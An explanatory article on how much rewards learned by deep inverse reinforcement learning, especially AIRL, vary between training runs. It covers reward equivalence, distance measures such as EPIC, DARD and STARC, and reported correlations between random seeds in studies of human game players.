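# How much the rewards learned by deep inverse reinforcement learning vary between training runs

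## What is a learned reward, and what can change it between runs?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from records of good behaviour, called demonstrations, and infers a reward that would explain them. Deep IRL represents that reward as a neural network. The method suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can score, such as driving or walking. Some researchers also use it to find out what a demonstrator was trying to achieve, in which case the reward itself is the result they want.

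A neural network trained twice on the same data rarely ends up with the same weights, so training a deep IRL model twice usually gives rewards with different values. A *run* here means one complete training of a reward model, with one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws) and one set of hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training starts). The *spread* is how much the rewards learned from identical demonstrations differ between runs.

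### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot moves along a corridor of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The room it occupies is the *state*. It has two *actions*, "left" and "right", which each move it one room in that direction, except that "left" in room 1 and "right" in room 3 leave it where it is. Each step is a *transition*, made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in room 3 and 0 for every other step.

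The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in room 1 and always presses "right" gets its first reward on the third step, and its return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. A robot that always presses "left" has a return of 0. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, and here that means always pressing "right".

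### Many rewards, one behaviour

If the reward is hidden, an observer sees only the robot going right and staying in room 3. Several rewards could explain this behavior, including a reward for being in room 3, a reward for pressing the right-hand button in any room, and a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem underconstrained for this reason. They add that some differences between candidate rewards never change the optimal policy, while others do, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach.

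The second sort can cause harm later. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

Two changes to a reward are harmless in the strict sense. One is *positive rescaling*, which multiplies the reward by a constant λ > 0. Every return grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. The other is *potential shaping*: pick any bounded function Φ of the state, the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T the added terms are

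γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. As the path gets longer, γᵀ goes to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Four rewards for the corridor show that equivalent rewards can look quite different. The progress reward is the room-3 reward shaped with potentials 0, 5 and 10 for the three rooms. The mistake penalty is the room-3 reward shaped with potentials 8.1, 9 and 10, the best return available from each room. The button reward is given for pressing "right", and no combination of shaping and rescaling turns the room-3 reward into it.

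| Step | Room-3 reward | Progress reward | Mistake penalty | Button reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, "right" | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 1, "left" | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Room 2, "right" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 2, "left" | 0 | −5 | −1.71 | 0 |
| Room 3, "right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 3, "left" | 1 | −4.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Return from room 1, always "right" | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Return from room 1, always "left" | 0 | 0 | −8.1 | 0 |

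Under each of the first three rewards, going right beats going left by exactly 8.1, but someone who read the columns without doing the algebra would probably describe three different goals.

Gleave and colleagues put two rewards in the same *equivalence class* when R_B = λR_A + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some λ > 0 and some Φ. This includes adding a constant c to every reward, which corresponds to setting Φ to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policy, and that any other kind of added term can change it unless one assumes more about the environment. More transformations are harmless under such assumptions, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set that preserves optimal policies.

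The equivalence holds for any environment dynamics, but only if the reward takes the real next state s′ as an input. Many learned rewards take only the state and the action, so their shaping term has the training environment's dynamics built in. Suppose somebody crosses the robot's wires so that "right" moves it left. Under the room-3 reward, the best policy still leads to room 3. The mistake penalty, stored as a table of rooms and buttons, still gives 0 for "right" and a negative number for "left", so its best policy is to stay in room 1 and press "right" for ever.

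### Choosing one explanation: maximum entropy

Most deep IRL builds on maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards. It models the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for entropy, or randomness in its choice of actions. The modelled probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some probability, so the model can treat a clumsy move in the demonstrations as a random mistake. Fitting raises the reward on what the demonstrator did and lowers it on what the model would do, until the model's behaviour matches the demonstrator's. Among all policies that match the demonstrator's statistics, the method chooses the most random, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with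 Average Reward* (2026) describes as the least biased explanation of the data.

This determines which policy to attribute to the demonstrator, but not the reward behind it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. A potential shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a given state, and the shift cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Doubling the reward, by contrast, generally makes the modelled demonstrator less random, unless the entropy bonus doubles with it. So a maximum-entropy method with a fixed bonus gets some information about the reward's scale from the demonstrations, even though the strictly optimal policy carries none.

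### One adversarial training loop

Taken literally, maximum-entropy fitting means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes. Adversarial methods avoid this by training the policy and the reward side by side. The reward comes from a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability D that a transition came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The loop below follows the accounts in Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and in Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*

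1. Roll out the policy. The program runs the current policy in the environment and stores the transitions. On the first pass this policy is a network with random weights, and its behaviour looks like it.
2. Update the discriminator. The program draws a batch of demonstration transitions and a batch of policy transitions, then adjusts the network so that D rises on the first batch and falls on the second. This is ordinary binary classification.
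3. Read off a reward. A common formula is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive wherever the discriminator rates a transition as more likely than not to be a demonstration.
4. Update the policy. Any reinforcement learning algorithm will do; it treats the numbers from step 3 as the reward.
5. Go back to step 1.

Researchers call the policy in this loop the *generator policy*. If training succeeds, its behaviour becomes so similar to the demonstrations that the discriminator can tell the two apart no better than by guessing.

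When the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, it outputs ½ for every state and action. Imitation has succeeded at that point, but a constant is no use as a reward, as Fu and colleagues point out about GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the 2016 method that theirs resembles.

### What AIRL puts inside the discriminator

Their answer, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, keeps the loop and fixes the form of the discriminator:

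D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f(s,a,s′) = g + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π(a|s) is the generator policy's probability of the action. The program looks up this probability and trains the networks g and h. Substituting this D into the formula from step 3 gives f − log π(a|s), so the policy trains on f plus an entropy bonus, as the maximum-entropy model requires. At the optimum D is still ½ everywhere, but now this means exp(f) must equal the demonstrator's action probabilities, so f retains the information that D's output no longer carries.

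At that point, f contains the *advantage*, which is how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. (The mistake penalty in the table is the corridor's advantage, leaving the entropy bonus aside.) The split into g and h is an attempt to recover the reward from the advantage. Because f has exactly the form of potential shaping, h should absorb the part of the score that only reflects how promising a state is, and g should keep the part that rewards being there.

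Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value of the state plus a constant, if several conditions hold. The true reward must depend on the state alone, g must receive only the state, the environment must be deterministic, and training must reach the exact optimum. Any two states must also be connected by a chain of states in which every two consecutive states can both be reached in one step from a common state. The corridor meets this last condition.

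Kang rechecked the proof in 2026 and found each of these conditions necessary. The failure most relevant to comparing runs occurs when g also takes the action as input. For any h, there is then a g that produces the same f, namely g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Two runs could therefore learn the same f and the same behaviour but different g.

"The learned reward" of an AIRL run can therefore mean at least three things: g alone, the combined score f, or the signal f − log π that trained the policy, which changes whenever the policy does. Anyone comparing runs has to state which one they are using.

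### Where chance enters

Suppose two runs share their demonstrations, code and settings. They can still part company in several places.

- The networks start from random weights. Orsini and colleagues saw how far this reaches when they pretrained the policy to copy the demonstrations before starting the loop. The policy usually got worse within a short time, because a randomly initialised discriminator and critic (the network that predicts returns) were driving its first updates.
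- The program draws minibatches at random, both from the demonstrations and from the stored policy transitions. Some regularisers, the devices that stop a network from overfitting, add draws of their own: dropout switches off random units, and mixup blends demonstration and policy data in random proportions.
- The environment may pick its starting state at random, and sometimes the outcome of an action too.
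- The policy explores. It samples its actions, or adds noise to them, so even identical policies in identical environments collect different data.
- Somebody decides when to stop.

The seed determines the first four, but a person chooses when to stop training. Fu and colleagues report that rewards from the end of training tend to explain only behaviour close to the current policy's, because later updates can erase the signal that an earlier policy received. This makes such rewards hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem, but don't claim to have removed it, by mixing policy samples from the previous 20 iterations into the discriminator's data.

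These sources also affect one another. The policy generates the discriminator's negative examples, and the discriminator provides the policy's reward. A small difference in the first few hundred steps therefore changes the data both networks train on later, whereas the dataset in ordinary supervised learning is fixed.

### Which settings act on what

Hyperparameters are the other way for two runs to differ. Orsini and colleagues varied 57 of them in their first sweep, which gives a fair idea of how many there are. Some act directly on the reward:

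- the formula that turns D into a reward, and any cap on its size;
- the discriminator's inputs (states, state-action pairs or whole transitions), depth, width and activation function;
- AIRL's two additions, the shaping term and the log π term;
- the discriminator's learning rate, its number of updates per policy update, and how far back its stored policy data goes;
- the regulariser and its strength.

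Other settings act on the policy: the reinforcement learning algorithm, the sizes of the policy and critic networks, their learning rates, the entropy weight, the exploration noise, how often the program replays old transitions, and whether the policy starts from pretraining. A few belong to both lists. The discount factor appears in both the return and the shaping term, and the batch size and observation normalisation apply to all the networks.

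Settings are divided only by where they act first. For example, a slower policy learner gives the discriminator different negative examples for longer, and that alone can change the reward. Published tuning results provide little evidence about such effects. Orsini and colleagues scored each configuration by the return its policy earned under the environment's own reward, so their results measure the quality of imitation rather than how much the learned rewards changed.

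That movement is hard to measure, even in the corridor. Suppose one run returns the room-3 reward and a second returns the mistake penalty. The two rewards are equivalent, but their values across the six possible steps, weighted equally, correlate at only 0.13. If a third run returns the button reward, its values correlate with those of the mistake penalty at 0.89, even though these two rewards are not equivalent. A useful comparison has to remove the effects of shaping and scale first, as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues does. Otherwise, we can't tell whether two runs that return different numbers have learned different rewards.

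## How can the difference between two learned rewards be measured?

Researchers usually judge a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and adding up the true reward that the policy collects. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that it underrates a good reward when the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and overrates a bad one when its faults lie in states that the policy never reaches. The method is even less useful for measuring how much rewards vary between runs, since two runs can learn quite different rewards that lead to equally good policies.

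Measuring the spread of learned rewards requires a distance between the rewards themselves that ignores shaping and positive scaling. Such a distance is called a *pseudometric*. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distance does, but it can be zero between two different rewards. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is the standard example, and most later measures are modifications of it.

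### How EPIC removes shaping

EPIC first replaces each reward with a canonical version that is the same for all rewards that differ by shaping. This needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Draw two states S and S′ independently from the first, and an action A from the second. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

We can see why this works by adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R and tracking it through the formula, with m denoting the average potential E[Φ(S)].

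- R(s,a,s′) gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γR(s′,A,S′), which averages over steps out of s′, gains γ²m − γΦ(s′). This cancels the γΦ(s′) above.
- −R(s,A,S′), which averages over steps out of s, gains Φ(s) − γm. This cancels the −Φ(s).
- −γR(S,A,S′) gains γm − γ²m, which cancels the two averages left over.

The sum is zero for any potential, but only because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential m. The last term also cancels any constant added to the whole reward.

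EPIC then compares the canonical rewards on a *coverage distribution*, which is the set of transitions, with their probabilities, on which the comparison takes place. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over these transitions, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its correlation with another reward, so it does not change D either. D is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

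### A world with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and an agent in either one can stay there or move to the other. Let γ = 0.5 and let all four transitions be equally likely. The reward R is 1 for arriving in B and 0 otherwise. The reward R′ is R shaped with the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4.

| Step | R | R′ | Canonical R | Canonical R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
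| A to B | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw columns correlate at 0.6, which would give a distance of 0.45 between two equivalent rewards. Canonicalising R′ uses its averages, which are 1.5 over steps out of A, −2.5 over steps out of B, and −0.5 overall. The canonical value of the step from A to B is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The same calculation applies to the other three steps. Both rewards have the same canonical values, so their EPIC distance is 0.

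Two other rewards are farther from R. A reward of 1 for staying put, in either state, has canonical values of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. These are uncorrelated with the canonical R, so the distance is 0.71. A reward for arriving in A is the exact opposite of R, so its distance from R is 1.

### Estimating the distance for a neural network

With more than a few states, nobody can average over every transition. Gleave and colleagues therefore draw a batch of N_V transitions (s,a,s′) from the coverage distribution and a second batch of N_M pairs (x,u), each a state and an action. For every transition in the first batch they compute

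R(s,a,s′) + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s′,u,x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s,u,x),

where both sums run over the second batch. They drop the last term of the exact formula, because it is the same number for every transition and a constant doesn't affect a correlation. The correlation across the first batch then gives the distance.

The computation required grows with N_V × N_M. With both batch sizes set to 32,768, 25 comparisons required about a billion reward evaluations in PointMass, a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. With batches of 4,096, the comparisons took 17 seconds and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken more than four hours. Computing time is therefore no reason to leave out direct comparisons when the reward networks have already been saved.

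### What a small distance guarantees

The return that an agent loses by following the wrong policy is its *regret*. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Gleave and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions,

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the two policies. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under each of the two policies. If either policy can make a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee. A uniform distribution always satisfies the condition, with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions.

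The constants in the bound are loose. In the two-state world, K is 4 and ‖R‖₂, taken as the root mean square over the four transitions, is 0.71, so the bound is about 90 × D. No policy in that world can lose more than 2, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.022. It still implies that regret goes to zero as D does, including under dynamics that differ from those of the training environment.

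Regret can be zero even when D is large. If the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of the agent's action, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

### Runs can agree and be wrong

EPIC is easier to apply to many runs at once if we treat it as an ordinary distance between points. Take each canonical reward, subtract its mean over the coverage distribution and divide by its standard deviation. Call the result Z. Then

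E[(Z_A − Z_B)²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 4D²,

so D is half the root-mean-square distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove a version of this identity that leaves out the subtraction. It requires the coverage distribution to match the distributions behind the canonicalisation, since only then does every canonical reward average to zero by itself.

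Each run is now a point on a sphere of radius 1, and so is the true reward Z*. Let M be the average of the points for a large number of independent runs. The deviations of the runs from M cancel on average, so the mean squared distance from Z* splits in two:

mean of |Z − Z*|² = |M − Z*|² + mean of |Z − M|².

For two runs drawn independently, the mean squared distance is twice the mean squared deviation from M. Dividing everything by 4 turns it back into EPIC distances:

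**mean D² to the truth = ¼|M − Z*|² + ½ × mean D² between runs.**

The first term on the right is the error that the runs share, and the second is the error that comes from their spread. If M is the average of only n runs and each pair consists of two different runs, the factor ½ becomes ½(1 − 1/n).

For example, suppose the root mean square distance is 0.6 from the runs to the truth and 0.2 between runs. The mean squared distance to the truth is then 0.36, and spread accounts for 0.02 of it. The other 0.34 would remain even if every run gave the same result. Someone who saw only the distance between runs could easily conclude that the method had found the right reward. In the two-state world, the extreme case is a method that always returns the reward for staying put when the true reward is R. Its runs are 0 apart and 0.71 from the truth.

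The shared term can't be zero while the runs differ, because the average of different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. For example, if half the runs reward staying put and half reward moving, their average is zero everywhere. Every run is 0.71 from R, so the mean squared distance is 0.5, which divides equally between shared error and spread. Because the rewards lie on a sphere, the root-mean-square distance between a large number of runs is also at most 0.71.

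If two runs are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward. Two runs that are close together may still both be far from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger clusters more, since several methods arrived at a similar result. But their suggestion is for models trained with different techniques or data. Runs that differ only in their seed share the same demonstrations and architecture, so their errors are likely to be similar too.

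If a reward's canonical version is constant, its standard deviation is zero and its correlation with any other reward is undefined. This happens when a discriminator has settled at ½ everywhere, so anyone computing the spread between runs has to decide how to treat such rewards.

### Where the rewards are compared

The distance between two rewards always depends on a coverage distribution, so the same two rewards can be close under one distribution and far apart under another. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how much the choice of distribution can mislead. They used the PointMaze environment, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

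Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward depended on which policy generated the transitions. The distance was 0.00005 with an expert policy, because the expert never goes near the spot where the two rewards differ. It was 0.017 with random actions and 0.397 with a mixture that switched between the expert policy and random actions during an episode. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

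The regret bound doesn't rule this out. An agent that optimises Mirage spends its time at a spot that is very rare in the random data, so K is so large that even a distance of 0.017 doesn't guarantee low regret.

Demonstrations are therefore a poor place to compare runs. They are narrow, and all the runs were fitted to them, so any measured spread will probably be too small. A distribution full of impossible transitions is also a poor choice, because most of the comparison then depends on events that never happen. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Mirage is a worst case by design. For the trained reward models that they tested, EPIC distances from the true reward changed by less than a factor of two across the three sources of transitions.

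Coverage also affects the canonicalisation. If a network's reward is too large by λ on a single transition, from x to x′ with action u, EPIC's correction to other transitions shifts by up to λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability of each state or action. Spreading the probability over many states and actions keeps this shift small.

### Two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) computes the returns of many whole episodes under each reward, correlates the two sets of returns and applies the same formula for D. It ignores how reward is distributed within an episode. Shaping changes a long episode's return only by −Φ(s₀), so if every episode starts in the same state, shaping shifts all returns equally and doesn't change the ERC distance.

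If the starting state varies, the ERC distance between two rewards can take almost any value. Shaping a reward with a large potential that differs between two starting states makes the return depend almost entirely on where the episode began. Shaping both rewards this way moves their distance towards 0, or towards 1 if the potentials have opposite signs. In PointMass, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56.

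ERC is sometimes more informative than EPIC. Gleave and colleagues wrote rewards to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, either run or backflip. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, which is a real similarity.

*Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) finds the shaped and rescaled version of the first reward that is closest to the second reward, and measures the remaining difference. It divides this by the difference that remains when the first reward is zero everywhere, so the result should lie between 0 and 1. NPEC isn't a pseudometric, because the distance from R_A to R_B may differ from the distance from R_B to R_A.

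The search is a bigger problem because, with neural networks, it needs gradient descent, which can stop short of the closest version. NPEC gave 0.58 for the same equivalent pair in PointMass, and its estimates often exceeded 1 in harder environments. Using NPEC to study training noise would add noise from a second training process.

### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC samples S and S′ independently, so canonicalisation requires the reward for going directly from any state to any other, even when that transition is impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is not meaningful for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain no such transitions, so the network's output for them is arbitrary.

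Two runs may agree on the reward for every transition that can happen and still give unrelated rewards to impossible ones, such as teleporting, because they started from different random weights. EPIC would count that disagreement as part of the spread between runs.

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment's transitions, which may itself be learned. Its canonical reward is

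R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ one that it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair two states with no direct step between them, but they are at least close together. In a multi-agent navigation task and a robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did. The price is that DARD ignores how the rewards would behave if the dynamics changed.

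Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which no shaping term does, so the transformed reward may not be equivalent to the original. Nobody had proved a regret bound for it either. They also give an example in which DARD can assign a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. In the example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and both rewards are zero on every step that can occur.

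Rewards are also hard to compare when they are known only for the transitions recorded in a log. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's estimate divides by the number of sampled states and actions even when most of the corresponding rewards are missing, so it no longer removes shaping properly.

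EPIC's estimate of a reward's canonical value can vary more when transitions are missing. One test used eight states and a constant reward with random shaping, so the canonical value should always have been 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the estimate rose from 0 with every transition present to 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Their measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), has eight terms:

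R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first four terms resemble DARD's, except that the fourth covers the whole sample instead of only the neighbourhood of s. These four terms leave some shaping behind, which the last four cancel. Most terms use only transitions that the agent could make, so fewer values are missing. In the paper's experiments, SRRD rated rewards inferred from the same agent as more similar, and those from different agents as less similar, than competing measures did.

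This advantage is smaller for two trained reward networks, because a network returns a value for any transition and so no values are missing. However, the values far from the training data may be unreliable. SRRD relies on those values less than EPIC does, but its computation grows with N_V × N_M², compared with N_V × N_M for EPIC with equal batches.

### Building the dynamics into the distance

Skalse and colleagues instead require two rewards to be at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Like shaping and scaling, moving reward between an action's possible next states preserves this ranking, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. They call this *S′-redistribution*, and it includes any change to the reward for impossible transitions.

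Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics work in three steps. A canonicalisation removes shaping and S′-redistribution together, a norm divides out the scale, and a metric measures the distance between the results. One such canonicalisation is

E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the return under R of some fixed policy that starts in s. Any policy will do, so long as it is the same for both rewards.

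The table shows the difference for the corridor from the previous section. It compares the corridor's room-3 reward, mistake penalty and button reward over the six possible steps. The EPIC columns use uniform distributions over rooms and buttons. The STARC column uses the policy "always right" and halves the distance so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

| Pair | No canonicalisation | EPIC, penalty uses the real next room | EPIC, penalty stored by room and button | STARC |
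|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-3 reward and mistake penalty | 0.66 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Room-3 reward and button reward | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistake penalty and button reward | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

EPIC gives the first pair a distance of 0 only when the penalty takes the real next room as an input. If the penalty is stored by room and button instead, its EPIC distance is 0.26 from the room-3 reward and slightly less from the button reward. STARC gives the first pair a distance of 0 in either form, because the two rewards rank every policy in the corridor identically. Two AIRL runs could differ in this way, so the reward network's inputs affect the spread that EPIC measures.

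Skalse and colleagues call a measure *sound* if a small distance guarantees a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They call it *complete* if a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would incur a large regret. They proved that in finite environments all STARC metrics are sound and complete, and that any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors.

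They also proved that no measure built like EPIC is sound. The best policy for a reward is the worst policy for its negative. If we shrink both rewards and add the same large reward to each, chosen so that it doesn't affect how policies rank in this environment, the added reward dominates both canonical rewards. The EPIC distance between them can then be made arbitrarily small, but an agent that follows the wrong one still gets the worst possible return.

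This is consistent with the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues, which multiplies the distance by ‖R_A‖₂, the overall size of the reward. The extra part makes that size huge compared with the returns at stake. In comparisons between runs, the EPIC distance seems more likely to be too large than too small, because independent runs will probably differ at random where no data constrained them and are unlikely to share a large irrelevant component.

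In practice, STARC's advantage is moderate. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and tested how well various measures correlated with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonicalisation above. A different norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

Estimation is harder in continuous environments. In a test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a STARC metric that runs from 0 to 2 gave an estimate of 0.90 for the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance is 0. The estimate for an exact opposite was 1.71, and the rewards in between were in the right order. A measure with that much upward bias can rank rewards, but it would show a large spread between runs that had learned equivalent rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing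 V for every reward brings back some of the computation that direct comparison was meant to avoid.

### Same policy, different distance

EPIC can assign a large distance to two rewards that lead to the same optimal policy. One might object that this distance doesn't matter if the behaviour is the same.

Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3 × 3 grid. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, although they have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policies differ. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can bring a penalty of 4, so the best policy is to walk along the top row, at a penalty of 1, to stay away from the edge. Under Path, the middle row is still best. The EPIC distance reflects this difference, which no test on a floor where every move succeeds could reveal.

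If the reward will be used only in the training environment, a difference that appears only on a slippery floor is harmless, and STARC with the training dynamics is the better measure. But ignoring such differences would understate how much the rewards vary between runs if someone wants to transfer the reward to another environment or read it as a description of the demonstrator's goal.

One limit of EPIC is that it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically under any dynamics. Skalse and colleagues describe two rewards that are nonzero only when the agent takes one particular action in state 1. The first is 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and a small amount ε if it moves to state 2, and the second swaps these values. Whatever the dynamics, the expected reward for that action is positive in both cases, so the two rewards rank all policies identically even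 though their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

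## How far apart are rewards learned from the same demonstrations?

The most detailed figures come from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted a separate reward to each person who played one of two computer games, then repeated the training with other random seeds. Nobody knows a person's true reward, so they could check whether the learned rewards agreed across runs but not whether they were right.

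In the first game, 52 participants had 30 seconds to steer a figure across roads with moving cars. Each participant played between 85 and 146 episodes. The game has five actions (wait or move up, down, left or right), and 113 numbers describe each state. In the second game, 47 participants drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car. This game also has five actions, but only 11 numbers describe each state.

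Kim and colleagues compared standard AIRL with their variant, SC-AIRL (State-Conditional AIRL), which assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead. SC-AIRL trains four policies on one shared reward. In the crossing game, each policy adds up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. Another network then mixes the four policies according to the state. It is trained after the reward is frozen, so it doesn't affect the reward.

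### Correlations between seeds

For each participant, Kim and colleagues took a set of states the participant had visited and computed the rewards that two trained networks gave to all five actions in each state. In the crossing game, the typical participant had 4,535 such states in the training data, which gives about 22,700 pairs of values. They computed the Pearson correlation over these pairs and averaged it across participants. The new states in the table come from episodes they kept out of training.

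| Rewards compared | Crossing, training states | Crossing, new states | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL, different runs | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.873 |
| Standard AIRL, different runs | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| SC-AIRL and standard AIRL, same seed | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.857 |
| Standard AIRL with and without its shaping term, same seed | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The crossing game had three runs per participant for both main methods, with seeds 42, 7 and 123. The highway game had three runs for SC-AIRL, one of them without a fixed seed, and two for standard AIRL.

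A few failed runs can't explain the disagreement in the crossing game. On the training states, the lowest correlation between two runs for any participant was 0.71 for SC-AIRL and 0.735 for standard AIRL. The lowest correlations in the highway game were 0.579 for SC-AIRL and 0.415 for standard AIRL, so a few drivers got quite different rewards from one run to the next.

Putting a correlation of 0.798 into the EPIC formula gives a distance of 0.32, compared with 0.71 for two unrelated rewards. Kim and colleagues correlated the raw outputs without canonicalising them, though, so this isn't an EPIC distance.

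Without that step, differences in shaping could make the correlations too low, and a large shared component with no effect on behaviour could make them too high. SC-AIRL has no separate shaping term, while standard AIRL has one that the comparison leaves out. However, standard AIRL's reward network takes the action as an input, so the learned reward can still contain some shaping.

The choice of which output to treat as the reward matters about as much as the choice of seed. Each run of standard AIRL produces both a reward r and a combined score f, which adds a shaping term to r. In the crossing game, the median correlation between r and f was 0.805 at seed 42. The shaping term accounted for a median of 41% of the variance of f. Someone who compared f from one run with r from another could mistake this difference for an effect of the seed.

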